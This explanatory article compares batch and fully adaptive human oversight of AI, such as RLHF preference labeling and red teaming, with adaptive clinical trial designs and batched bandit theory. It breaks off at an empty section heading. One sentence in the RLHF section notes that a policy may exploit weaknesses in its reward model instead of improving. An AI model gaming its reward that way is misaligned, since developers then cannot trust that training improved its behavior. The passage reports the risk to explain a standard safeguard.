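# Batch or Fully Adaptive Human Oversight of AI: What Adaptive Clinical Trials Teach About Timing and Validity

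## What do batch and fully adaptive oversight mean, and how do they resemble a clinical trial?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people judge what an AI system does and then acting on their judgments. For large language models, which respond to written requests (prompts) with text, it takes three main forms. During training, the developer pays people to say which of two responses they prefer, and these choices, called preference labels, guide further training. Red teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail, such as a prompt that gets a normally cautious model to explain how to break into a house. Once a system is in use, for example to sort insurance claims, reviewers may check all of its decisions or only a sample, and the operator may increase or reduce the checking based on what they find.

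All three raise a question of timing. A developer can act once after collecting every judgment, act after each of several rounds, or change something after every answer. A batch, or round, is a group of observations that people collect under one fixed rule, using the results only when the group is complete. Oversight is fully adaptive when the rule changes after every observation, or nearly so. This is usually an allocation rule, which decides which option the next patient, prompt or test receives.

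Medical statisticians have long argued about this choice. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) traces the argument to a 1933 proposal by the statistician William Thompson to use accumulating results to assign more patients to the more promising treatment. How far the statisticians' conclusions apply to AI depends on how closely the collection of human judgments resembles a trial. Preference labels are the best place to start the comparison because the procedure for collecting them is the most explicit.

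### How human feedback trains a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already answer questions because its developer has trained it on complete examples of good answers. Four steps follow.

The model first produces two or more responses to each prompt. Researchers call the model a policy at this point, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

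A rater then reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other.

Next the developer fits a reward model, which predicts from the labels which response people would prefer. Typically this is a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the reward r. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties rewards to choices:

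P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Because the formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can rank responses but cannot fix an absolute score.

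The last step is the policy update. The model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No raters take part in this step, and the reward model is an imperfect substitute for them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, warn that a policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses rather than improve. Developers therefore maximize the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model they began with.

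The developer can stop there, or it can have the updated policy write the next pairs of responses and send those to raters. A good reason to continue is the common view, reported by Lambert, that preference data work best when they are "on-policy", which here means that the responses come from the current model or a close relative. Commercial practice also leans toward rounds. Lambert says that vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, that a typical contract runs for six weeks, and that buyers should expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

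### Trials, arms and interim analyses

A randomized trial compares treatments by assigning patients to them at random. The patients on one treatment form an arm, a word statisticians often use for the treatment too. PANDA's *Adaptive design*, part of a University of Sheffield guide to such trials, gives the example of RATPAC, which took place in emergency departments. One arm received a rapid test for cardiac markers and the other received routine care. The outcome was successful discharge, meaning that the patient went home within four hours and had no cardiac admission in the next 30 days. The investigators expected 50% of patients to succeed under routine care and hoped for 55% with the test. They needed 1,565 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a type I error (declaring a difference when none exists).

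About 13% of patients succeeded under routine care and 32% with the test, a gap nearly four times as wide as the trial's planners had assumed. Far fewer patients would have been enough to show the difference, but the design was fixed, so the trial kept recruiting.

An interim analysis, which is a planned look at the accumulated data before the study ends, might have stopped it. A group sequential design includes a few such looks, and the trial may stop early at any of them. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US drug regulator's edition of an international draft guideline, counts a trial as adaptive only if its protocol sets out the possible changes before the trial begins. A change that somebody thinks of after seeing surprising results falls outside the definition, even if it is sensible.

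Response-adaptive randomization (RAR) changes each treatment's chance of being chosen as outcomes come in. In a conventional two-arm trial, every patient has the same fixed chance of receiving each treatment, usually one half. Under RAR, as Robertson and colleagues define it, each patient's chance of receiving a given treatment depends on the treatments and outcomes of all earlier patients. In the simplest version of Thompson's idea, if treatment A has a 0.8 probability of being better given the data so far, the next patient has a 0.8 chance of receiving A.

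Early on, such a figure rests on only a handful of patients, so a few lucky outcomes can change it substantially. Most trials of this kind therefore start with a burn-in, a period of fixed and usually equal allocation. Wilson et al. (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found a burn-in in 88% of the RAR trials they reviewed.

### One scale of schedules

These designs differ in how many results each decision can draw on. Suppose a study makes N observations in batches of size b, and suppose for the moment that results arrive at once. When the time comes to allocate observation i, the rule can use the results of all complete earlier batches, which number

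b × ⌊(i − 1) / b⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. If b equals N, the figure is zero from start to finish: a single batch, like RATPAC. If b is 1, the figure is i − 1, and the rule can use everything that has happened so far, as in the textbook form of RAR. Everything else lies between. With 20,000 observations in batches of 5,000, observation number 12,000 benefits from the first 10,000 results and not from the 1,999 that came after them.

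Language model researchers have names for parts of the same scale. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared three schedules over 200,000 prompts, each of which yielded one choice between two responses. The offline version gathers all the choices on responses from the original model, then fits one reward model and optimizes the policy. The periodic version produces a new policy after every 25,600 choices, about eight in all, and each new policy generates the responses for the next round. The online version updates after every 64 choices, about 3,000 times in all.

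Strictly speaking, then, even the "online" schedule works in batches, though the difference between a batch of 64 and a batch of 1 hardly matters on a scale that runs to 200,000. Two other features of the experiment matter more, and either could explain part of any advantage for the online schedule. First, the choices came from a simulator, a reward model that Google had trained on real human feedback, so no update had to wait for a person to read anything. Second, the schedules differed in more than timing. The periodic version trained afresh from the original model each time, while the online version adjusted the existing model a little at a time.

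### Where the match holds and where it fails

Existing papers already make part of the comparison with trials. Liu and colleagues translate RLHF terms into statistical ones: a prompt is a covariate (a known characteristic of the case), a response is a draw from a probability distribution, and a label is a comparison outcome that reflects a hidden utility. They also treat choosing which comparisons to collect as an experimental design problem. Robertson and colleagues note that the Bayesian form of RAR is Thompson sampling, which has been very popular in machine learning but which trialists have mostly not used. The full pairing below goes beyond both papers, and its rows for patients and follow-up time, in particular, are inferences from how the two procedures work.

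| Clinical trial | Oversight by preference labels |
|---|---|
| Patient | Labeled comparison (one prompt, two responses, one rater) |
| Treatment | Response policy, the version of the model that writes the responses |
| Outcome | Preference label |
| Follow-up time | Labeling time plus retraining time |
| Allocation | Rule for choosing which prompts and pairs go to raters |
| Interim analysis | Update at the end of a round |

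The comparison in the second row is the weakest. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so early and late patients' outcomes bear on the same quantity and investigators can pool them. A model changes with each update and then produces the next data. In the periodic schedule above, raters in round two compare responses from a policy that did not exist in round one. A trial would look like this if chemists reformulated the drug after each interim analysis and gave every later patient the new compound. Old labels still help, but only because the reward model generalizes from the old policy's responses to the new one's, and it isn't guaranteed to do so well.

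This difference gives a developer a motive for frequent updates that trialists lack, because each update improves the options themselves, whereas adapting a trial only increases the share of patients on the better treatment. It also makes results harder to pool across rounds, which is already difficult in a trial, where the treatments stay the same.

The outcome row is a loose match in another way. Successful discharge is close to what the RATPAC investigators cared about, but a preference label is one person's opinion about two texts, and another person might well have chosen differently. Each patient is also a new subject, while one rater may supply hundreds of labels, all influenced by the same habits. On the other hand, the rater sees both responses to the prompt, whereas each RATPAC patient received only one type of care.

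The trial literature is still relevant, because much of its mathematics concerns the order of events (which results people had when they made a decision) rather than what the treatments are. The match is also closer for the other two kinds of oversight. A red team that attacks one fixed version of a model, or reviewers who sample a system's decisions between updates, study something that stays the same, much as a drug does.

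### Learning and certifying

Whether frequent updating is a good idea depends on what the labels are for. PANDA distinguishes the learning objectives of a phase 2 trial, which looks for early signs of activity and picks out promising treatments, from the confirmatory objectives of phase 3. AI developers likewise may use labels to learn, which means finding better behavior with few labels, or to certify, which means estimating how often a system fails, with an error margin that an outsider could rely on.

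The measures of success differ accordingly. Robertson and colleagues list measures of benefit to the trial's patients, such as the expected number of successes or the proportion who get the best treatment, and measures of how sound the conclusions are, such as the type I error rate and the bias of an estimate. A related measure of the first kind is regret, the total loss from using worse options while learning which is best. Patients bear that loss in a trial, but hardly anyone does in preference labeling, where reading a poor response does a rater little harm and the final policy is what matters. When a deployed system learns from its own reviewed mistakes, its users bear the loss, so the ethical case for adapting quickly applies fully, as it does in a trial.

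A schedule that serves one aim can undermine the other. Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and on 20% of a rare kind that makes up 1% of the prompts users send. Users then see a failure on about 1.2% of their prompts. An adaptive red team will soon discover the rare kind and concentrate on it. If it spends 90% of its attempts there, about 18% of all its attempts will produce a failure. This is an excellent way to find failures, but the 18% overstates the rate users experience by a factor of about fifteen. RAR can distort the evidence in a similar way. The FDA draft cautions that shifting patients toward the most effective arm may leave too few on a treatment that works slightly less well but has a better balance of benefit and risk.

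Certifying a model also requires keeping it unchanged while failures are counted. If the developer updates it halfway through, the resulting failure rate describes neither the old version nor the new one.

### A worked case: 20,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has the budget for 20,000 comparisons and can send raters 1,000 a day. Labeling a comparison and retraining the policy on the answer takes five days in total. Sending all the comparisons takes 20 days. If the developer divides them into R rounds and waits for each update before starting the next round, the project takes 20 + 5R days.

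A single batch takes 25 days, four rounds of 5,000 take 40, and twenty rounds of 1,000 take 120. An update after every comparison would take 100,020 days, or about 274 years. The last figure overstates the delay for adaptive methods, because small incremental updates like those of Asghari and colleagues would shorten the retraining part of the five days, though not the labeling part, which depends on how fast people read. The developer could instead keep sending comparisons while it waits and finish collecting on day 20 under any schedule, but it would then choose many of them using a model not yet updated with the pending results.

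## How often do clinical trials adapt, and what do extra updates gain?

In the labeling project just described, going from four rounds to twenty added 80 days. Trialists also have to weigh what extra updates gain, both when they use interim results to stop a trial early and when they use them to change which treatment the next patients receive. The gain from extra interim analyses is easier to calculate for stopping.

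### Stopping early

Granholm, Jensen and colleagues (2025) say in their practical guide, *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, that group sequential trials typically have only a few interim analyses. Some arithmetic shows why more analyses would add little.

Suppose a trial comparing two treatments on a normally distributed outcome needs 1,000 patients if its planners analyze the results once, at the end. They accept a 5% risk of type I error and want a 90% chance of detecting a difference of a certain size. They will declare a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the gap).

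Now they add one interim analysis, halfway through. Two analyses give chance two opportunities to produce a false alarm, so the threshold at both has to rise, to 2.18 standard errors. To keep the 90% chance of detection, the maximum size has to rise too, to 1,100 patients. In return, if the difference is as large as they planned for, the trial has a 58.9% chance of stopping after 550 patients. Its average size is

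0.589 × 550 + 0.411 × 1,100 ≈ 776

The same calculation for up to five evenly spaced analyses, with one constant threshold in each design, gives these figures:

| Analyses, counting the last | Maximum patients | Average patients if the difference is as planned | Saved by the latest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| 2 | 1,100 | 776 | 224 |
| 3 | 1,151 | 721 | 55 |
| 4 | 1,183 | 697 | 24 |
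| 5 | 1,207 | 685 | 12 |

The first interim analysis provides about 70% of the total saving. Later analyses add less because a trial that gathers enough evidence between two analyses must still continue until the next one, on average for half the gap between them. Each added analysis shortens that gap by less than the one before, while the threshold for stopping keeps rising.

These figures are also fairly generous. Granholm and colleagues note that a constant threshold generally gives smaller trials on average than the other common choice, a threshold that starts strict and loosens. And if the treatments are equally good, the trial will rarely stop early, so the design with five analyses will use more patients on average than the fixed design.

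When planners have badly misjudged the difference between arms, the timing of the first analysis matters more than the number of analyses. In RATPAC, the emergency department trial, the planners expected a difference of 5 percentage points, and the observed difference was 19. With a fifth of the planned patients, 313 in each arm, a difference that large would have been nearly six standard errors, so the first of five analyses would almost certainly have stopped the trial. A single analysis at the halfway point would have done so too, but only after two and a half times as many patients.

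A developer comparing two fixed versions of a model on preference labels could use the same table. If a single final analysis needs 10,000 independent labels, one interim analysis lowers the average number needed to about 7,760, and four lower it to about 6,850. The table does not apply to a project in which every round produces a new model.

### A rule for changing allocation

For response-adaptive randomization, Robertson and colleagues describe a widely studied rule that two biostatisticians, Thall and Wathen, proposed in 2007. If p is the probability, given the data so far, that treatment A is better than treatment B, the next patient receives A with probability

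p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)

When each outcome is a success or a failure, a statistician can find p by first treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for each treatment, then using the results to update how plausible each rate is. If A has succeeded in 12 of 20 patients and B in 8 of 20, p is about 0.9.

The exponent c sets how strongly allocation follows p. The rule raises the odds in favor of A to the power c. If p is 0.9, those odds start at 9 to 1. With c = 0 they become even, which is ordinary equal randomization. With c = 0.25 they become 1.73 to 1, so the next patient has about a 63% chance of receiving A. With c = 0.5 the chance is 75%, and with c = 1, Thompson's original proposal, it is 90%.

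Thall and Wathen suggested either holding c at 1/2 or letting it grow as i/(2n), where i is the patient's place in the sequence and n is the planned number of patients. Under the second option, in a trial of 200 patients, c is 0.25 for the 100th patient and 0.5 for the last. When p is 0.9, even the last patient has only a 75% chance of being assigned to A.

The growing schedule starts cautiously so that a few early results don't strongly skew treatment assignment. If the first two patients on A succeed and the first two on B fail, p is already 0.95. With c = 1, the fifth patient would have a 95% chance of receiving A, based on only four patients. Under the growing schedule, the chance is about 51%.

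Robertson and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials under each version of the rule. Each trial had 200 patients, and the true success rates were 25% and 35%.

| Rule | Average successes | Chance that the worse arm gets over 20 patients more than the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomization | 60 | 6.9% |
| c = i/(2n) | 63 | 3.8% |
| c = 1/2 | 64 | 8.5% |
| c = 1 | 65 | 13.7% |

Giving every patient the better treatment from the start would average 70 successes. Full-strength adaptation achieves half of the possible gain, but it doubles the risk of a serious imbalance toward the worse treatment. The growing schedule keeps three of the five extra successes and has a lower risk than equal randomization, which can produce unequal arms by chance because it assigns each patient independently. All four rules could use every earlier result at each allocation but differed in how strongly they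 responded, which matters here at least as much as how often they respond.

With 654 patients, which gives equal randomization an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the risk at c = 1 falls to 4.2%. A longer trial has more time to recover from a bad start, although some trials never do.

### The ECMO trial

The best-known case of adaptation on very little data is a 1985 trial in newborn babies with respiratory failure. It compared conventional treatment with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The investigators assigned treatments using a rule called randomized play-the-winner. In its standard form, the rule works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each patient gets the treatment shown on the ball drawn, and the ball goes back. If the treatment succeeds, another ball for that treatment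 is added. If it fails, a ball for the other treatment is added.

After one survival on ECMO and one death under conventional treatment, such an urn holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next baby has a 75% chance of ECMO, and every further survival on ECMO raises that chance. Robertson and colleagues recount that all 11 babies who received ECMO survived and the one baby who received conventional treatment died.

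The result was hard to interpret. Suppose the treatments were equally good and one of the 12 babies was going to die whichever treatment it received. Given the sizes of the arms, the chance that this baby would be the one in the control arm is 1 in 12, or about 8%. So by the usual 5% standard, 11 survivals out of 11 on ECMO against none out of 1 in the control arm do not establish a difference. If each arm had had six babies, and every ECMO baby had survived and every control baby had died, the corresponding chance would have been 1 in 924. But six babies would have died instead of one, and the rule was meant to avoid such deaths.

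The trial has therefore drawn two criticisms. One is that its control arm had only one baby. This imbalance helped to motivate a second trial with fixed randomization, which meant assigning more babies to conventional treatment. Wilson et al. instead identify the main issue as the withholding of ECMO from the baby who died. Both criticisms have merit, and a different updating schedule could not have resolved both, because stronger evidence required giving more babies what looked like the worse treatment.

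Robertson and colleagues report that the controversy left RAR little used in trials for about 20 years. They object to judging the whole method by ECMO, since play-the-winner is only one of many rules. That seems right, because in their 200-patient simulations the same rule was among the milder ones, averaging 61 successes with about a 1% chance of a serious imbalance toward the worse treatment. The 1985 trial went wrong because it combined a tiny sample with adaptation from the first patient.

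### How long to wait before adapting

One remedy is a burn-in. A 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine added one to the same urn rule so that the control arm could not end up almost empty. There is little agreement on how long a burn-in should be. Among the 49 trials for which Wilson et al. could work out the length, it ranged from under 3% to 57% of the planned patients, with a median of 20%.

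Tang, Baas and colleagues (2026), in *A burn-in(g) question*, examined burn-in length for two-arm trials with success-or-failure outcomes. They used Thompson's rule at full strength (c = 1), so that the burn-in was the only restraint on adaptation. They calculated the probabilities exactly instead of simulating. The numbers of patients and successes in each arm describe such a trial at any moment, and the next patient can change them in only four ways. By carrying the probabilities forward one patient at a time, they obtained the chance of every possible final result, for every burn-in length, in trials of up to 240 patients.

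Without a burn-in, the tests that trialists commonly use declared false differences substantially more often than they should. A longer burn-in reduced the problem, but even one lasting more than half the trial did not eliminate it. Only tests designed around the allocation rule guaranteed the intended error rate. The length of the burn-in also strongly affected the chance of detecting a real difference and the benefit to participants, and each was often greatest somewhere between no burn-in and a trial with no adaptation. Participants can benefit from a delay in favoring the better treatment, probably because a rule that adapts immediately sometimes keeps favoring the worse one.

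Tang and colleagues cite earlier advice to allow a burn-in of 20 to 30 patients per arm, but consider it too broad because the best length probably varies with the rule, the outcome and the size of the trial. A softer exponent serves part of the same purpose as a burn-in, so designers often use both. The worked example from Granholm and colleagues, a trial of three drugs for an irregular heartbeat in intensive care, waits for 500 patients' results before its first analysis. It then updates after every 250 more, up to 10,000, with c = 0.5 and a guaranteed share of at least 25% for each drug while all three remain. The design allows up to 39 analyses, far more than a group sequential trial would have, but tightly limits what each one can change.

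### What RAR trials do in practice

Wilson et al. looked for every trial that had planned to use RAR and found 65, starting with ECMO. They missed the fluoxetine trial, which falls within the 18-year gap they report after ECMO. Their search still gives the broadest available picture of how often such trials update.

Of the 65 trials, 54 used Bayesian rules like the formula above. Five aimed for an allocation that was optimal by some mathematical criterion, two used simpler rules such as play-the-winner, and four were reported in too little detail to classify. Most of the 65 had more than two arms.

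Wilson et al. report the number of interim analyses for 33 trials, though they had to estimate it from the calendar for 13. Fourteen trials planned five or fewer analyses, six planned between six and ten, and thirteen planned more than ten. The trial with the most was automated and recalculated its probabilities every 24 hours for three months, about 91 times in all. Trials evidently do not usually update after every patient.

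Slow outcomes are one reason. The median time to observe the primary outcome was 56 days, and a quarter of the trials needed 90 days or more. In a trial with the median delay, an update can use no primary outcomes from patients who enrolled in the previous eight weeks, however often statisticians run updates.

It is hard to tell what all this updating achieved. Wilson et al. report that trials with results recruited 22% fewer patients than planned, on average. But more than 85% of the trials combined RAR with other adaptations, most often early stopping. By the arithmetic above, early stopping alone can produce a reduction that large. The average also includes a trial that stopped after recruiting four patients because the condition was too rare, which counts as a 92% reduction. Nine trials recruited more patients than planned, some by only one or two.

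The review also found, encouragingly, that no trial assigned more patients to the treatment finally judged least effective. This comparison was possible in only 14 of the 64 sets of results. In most of the others it did not apply, for instance because no treatment proved effective.

### One participant at a time, or in groups

Isolating the effect of frequency requires running the same rule at different intervals. *Preference-adaptive randomization in comparative effectiveness studies* (French, Small and colleagues, 2015) did this in simulations for a trial of payments to help people stop smoking. The trial compared usual care with four kinds of financial incentive, two of which required participants to deposit their own money. Many people were likely to refuse those two. The goal was to have equal numbers of people in each arm who accepted their assigned offer, so the rule gave an arm a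 higher chance of selection when fewer people had accepted it. This is close to the opposite of ordinary RAR, which assigns more people to the arms that are succeeding.

French and colleagues defined efficiency accordingly. At each point in the trial they took every arm's share of the accepting participants, subtracted the ideal share of 0.2 and squared the result. They added up these squares over the whole trial and took the inverse. Across 30 scenarios, the average efficiency relative to updating after every 20 participants was:

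| Participants between updates | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

Twenty times as many updates brought a 21% improvement. The measure uses squares, so the typical deviation from equal shares was about 9% smaller. It does not directly measure how many people stopped smoking. The conditions favored frequent updating because participants accepted or refused as soon as they learned their assignment.

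Under the formula, each update multiplies an arm's previous chance by the inverse of its number of acceptances so far, then rescales all the chances to add up to 1. If one arm has half as many acceptances as another, an update doubles its chance relative to the other arm's, and a second update soon afterward nearly doubles it again. Shorter intervals therefore make the correction stronger as well as more prompt, and the simulation cannot show how much of the 21% comes from each.

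The real trial updated its assignment probabilities after every third participant, because updating after each one would have complicated the web portal. In the largest group of participants, strong correction swung the chance of assignment to one deposit arm from under 5% to over 80% during early enrollment. After seven weeks and nearly 1,000 participants, the investigators saw that people were refusing the deposits far more often than expected. The rule was sending so many participants to the unpopular arms that possibly no arm would have filled. The investigators capped the share going to the deposit arms and adjusted the limits three more times. The three popular arms finished with 442 to 472 accepting participants each, and the deposit arms with 75 and 71.

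Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses*, tested grouping with a rule closer to ordinary RAR. It has a target share for each treatment, which it estimates from the results so far. For success rates P₁ and P₂, the target for treatment 1 is

√P₁ / (√P₁ + √P₂)

This share minimizes the expected number of failures for a given precision in the final comparison. If the success rates are 0.9 and 0.5, the target for treatment 1 is 57.3%. When more than the target share of patients have received treatment 1, the rule cuts the next patients' chance of receiving it to two thirds of the target, or 38%. When fewer have, the rule cuts the chance of receiving treatment 2 to two thirds of its own target, which raises the chance of receiving treatment 1 to about 72%.

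The original version, ERADE, updates after every patient. The new one, Group ERADE, updates after each group of patients, and groups averaged ten patients in these simulations. Each simulated trial had 200 patients, including a burn-in of 20, so ERADE made about 180 updates and Group ERADE about 18. With immediate outcomes, the average proportion of failures differed between the two by at most 0.001, or a fifth of a patient per trial, in all nine scenarios. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.5, both versions averaged about 54 failures, compared with 60 under equal allocation, so grouping kept practically all of the benefit of adapting.

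This is compatible with the 21% that French and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. Updating after every patient kept ERADE's allocation closer to its average. Grouping raised the variance of the final share by about 5% to 50%, depending on the scenario, based on squaring the reported standard deviations. This had no visible effect on failures because the shares hardly varied under either version. In one scenario, for example, the standard deviation rose from 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. Frequent updates can therefore keep proportions closer to a target without making a noticeable difference to patients.

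For preference labels, this suggests that a developer who wants a certain share of comparisons to go to each kind of prompt can set the shares batch by batch and lose little. It is weaker evidence about updating the model itself, because Zhang and Zhang's treatments stayed the same throughout.

### Looking without adapting

Researchers can also monitor a trial's results continuously without changing the trial. In 2026, the FDA announced that two companies had begun trials that report outcomes and safety signals to the agency in real time. AstraZeneca's is a phase 2 trial in mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen's is an earlier-phase trial in small cell lung cancer. Normally, hospitals send data to the company, which analyzes them before submitting them to the agency. The FDA's commissioner said that key signals can take years to arrive. The agency hopes to spot safety problems sooner and shorten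 the pause between development phases. Its announcement describes no change in how patients receive their treatments.

The standard definitions already include this distinction. *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline by Dimairo, Pallmann and colleagues (2020), defines an interim analysis as one that informs a change to the trial, which a live data feed need not do. Regulators' definitions are less settled, since the 2025 edition of the E20 guideline was still a draft. The FDA planned to choose participants for a wider real-time pilot in August 2026, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

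The operator of an AI system chooses the same two settings. They can check failure reports every hour but change the amount of human review only once a month, under a rule written beforehand. Continuous monitoring makes that rule harder to follow, because anyone who sees the latest figures can act on them early. Dimairo and colleagues class ad hoc changes like these as unplanned and ask trialists to report them separately, with reasons.

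## How many rounds does the mathematics say are needed?

In Zhang and Zhang's simulations, updating after every ten patients worked about as well as updating after every one. Theoretical results show that a handful of batches can achieve nearly the same worst-case guarantee as continuous updating, even with 20,000 observations, provided the options stay the same throughout. Hundreds of batches may be needed when the options or the cases change unpredictably.

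### The bandit problem

Bandit theory takes its name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has T plays to divide among several machines with unknown average payouts. Each play earns something and reveals a little about that machine. In a trial, the machines are treatments and the plays are patients.

Regret is the loss from using worse options while learning. With two options whose average results differ by Δ, regret equals Δ times the expected number of uses of the worse option. If the success rates are 55% and 45%, splitting 20,000 observations equally loses 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 successes.

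A fully adaptive rule can do much better. Telling two options apart takes about 1/Δ² observations, because the chance error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Losing up to Δ on each of those observations adds up to a total loss of about 1/Δ, so the loss grows as the gap shrinks, until Δ reaches about 1/√T. Below that, even T observations are too few to detect the gap, but the total loss is at most Δ × T, which is less than about √T. The worst-case regret therefore grows as √T, which is about 141 when T is 20,000.

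### Choosing the size of the first batch

*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when the rule can change only a few times. The main motivation was clinical trials, where investigators treat groups of patients at once and use each group's results to design the next stage.

With two batches, the natural plan is to divide the first equally between the options and give the whole second batch to whichever did better. The table shows the average number of successes lost out of 20,000 observations, using a normal approximation:

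| Size of first batch | Success rates 55% and 45% | Success rates 51% and 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 737 | 43 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 74 |

A first batch of 5,000 wastes 2,500 observations on a plainly worse option when the gap is wide, but a first batch of 737 leads to the wrong choice 29% of the time when the gap is narrow. Anyone who knew the gap could choose a suitable size and would need only two batches. Perchet and colleagues assume the gap is unknown, so they choose the size that minimizes the worst-case loss.

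A first batch of size t can cause a loss of about t if the gap between the options is large. If the gap is about 1/√t, just too small to detect, choosing the wrong option afterward can cause a loss of about T/√t. These losses are equal when t is T^(2/3), or 737 for T = 20,000.

More batches allow a small first batch followed by larger ones for closer contests. If one batch ends after s observations and the next after t, a gap that was just too small to detect at s can cost about t/√s. The best schedule makes this figure, a, the same for every batch. The first batch then ends at a, the second at a√a, and each later one at a times the square root of the previous endpoint. Requiring the last of M batches to end at T gives

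a = T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that worst-case regret grows at this rate for any number of options, leaving aside logarithms and a factor for the number of options. They also proved that no batched method can do substantially better. For 20,000 observations the formula gives:

| Batches | Rate term | Observations completed at the end of each batch |
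|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 737 | 737; 20,000 |
| 3 | 287 | 287; 4,860; 20,000 |
| 4 | 197 | 197; 2,760; 10,335; 20,000 |
| 5 | 166 | 166; 2,137; 7,670; 14,531; 20,000 |
| Fully adaptive | 141 | After every observation |

These growth rates leave out constants, so they are useful for comparing schedules, but the figure of 287 is not a forecast of 287 lost successes. A second batch removes most of the penalty, and going from five batches to 20,000 improves the rate term by only 15%.

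With M batches and T observations, the penalty for batching is a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). Each added batch roughly halves the exponent, so about log log T batches are enough to match the fully adaptive rate. That number grows slowly. If the outer logarithm is base 2 and the inner one is natural, it is 3.3 for 20,000 observations and 4.8 for a trillion.

Equal batches do badly by this measure. Four rounds of 5,000, as in the earlier labeling example, have a rate term of 5,000, because a very bad option keeps its share of the entire first round. The growing schedule with four batches has a rate term of 197 and requires the same number of waits for labeling and retraining, so it takes no extra days.

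### Dropping the worse options

Gao and colleagues reach their rate with a procedure called batched successive elimination:

1. Divide the batch equally among the surviving options.
2. When the batch ends, compare each option's average result so far with the best average.
3. Drop every option that trails by more than a set margin, then start the next, larger batch.
4. Give the entire last batch to the survivor with the best average, however small its lead.

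The margin is √(γ log(TK)/n), where K is the number of options, T is the total number of observations, n is the number of observations on each remaining option, and γ sets how cautious the procedure is. With two options, three batches, 20,000 observations and γ = 1, each option has about 143 observations after the first batch, and an option is dropped if it trails the other by 0.27. After the second batch, each has 2,430 observations, and trailing by 0.066 is enough. These margins suit outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Outcomes recorded as success or failure vary less, so margins half as wide would be enough.

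The last batch contains 15,140 observations, all on one option. Perchet and colleagues explain that exploring further would be pointless because no later decision could use the information. They also describe an informal version of this sequence in medicine: a pilot, a full trial, and then use of the treatment in everyone who may benefit. On that reading, much of the last batch lies outside the trial. In AI, the last batch would correspond to using a chosen model after release, and the labeling project would supply only the earlier batches. This comparison is an inference from the structure of the problem.

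Letting interim results determine the batch sizes hardly changes the rate. Gao and colleagues proved that no such scheme can gain more than a factor of about M², which is tiny compared with T. But it can help when there are many options. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*, Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) set the size of each batch according to how many options remain. In some cases, such as when one option is nearly as good as the best and many others are far worse, this improves the guarantee by a factor as large as the number of options.

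Simulations also support using a small number of batches. With 50,000 observations on three options whose outcomes averaged 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, Gao and colleagues found that four batches performed nearly as well as a standard algorithm that updates after every observation. Perchet and colleagues simulated normally distributed outcomes with a gap of 0.1 between the options' averages and between 10,000 and 40,000 observations. Their five-batch schedule had lower regret than UCB2, an adaptive algorithm that used about 50 batches. UCB2 generally did better in their other settings, but it can make a study take much longer. For a study that measures infections six months after treatment, they estimated a duration of 1.5 years with their batches and 28 years with UCB2.

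### Why easy problems need more rounds

A schedule can meet the √T guarantee and still waste many observations on easy problems. Twenty observations might be enough to identify an option that nearly always fails, but the three-batch schedule gives it 143. A stricter guarantee requires the regret to be close to the lowest possible for every gap Δ. That lowest regret is about (log T)/Δ for each inferior option.

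Suppose the evidence against an option becomes sufficient just after a batch ends. The option stays in use until the next batch ends, so it can receive more observations than necessary, by a factor as large as the ratio of the two endpoints. In the three-batch schedule, the second endpoint is 17 times the first. To keep the excess within a fixed factor, each endpoint must be a fixed multiple of the previous one, so the number of batches needed to reach T observations is proportional to log T. If the endpoints double each time, 20,000 observations take about 14 batches.

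With M batches and T observations, the multiple has to be about T^(1/M). For 20,000 observations, it is 27 with three batches, 7.2 with five and 2.7 with ten. Gao and colleagues proved that the strict guarantee needs at least about log T / log log T batches, and Esfandiari and colleagues achieved it with a number of batches proportional to log T. Using more batches than that, or even updating after every observation, improves regret by at most a constant factor.

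Constants matter a great deal at this scale, though. For two options with a gap of 0.1, 20,000 observations and ten batches, the bound proved by Esfandiari and colleagues limits expected regret to about 3,300. Choosing the worse option every time would give a regret of only 2,000. The theorem therefore describes how regret grows in very large problems but gives no useful guarantee for a project of this size, for which simulations are a better guide.

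### Pairwise preferences

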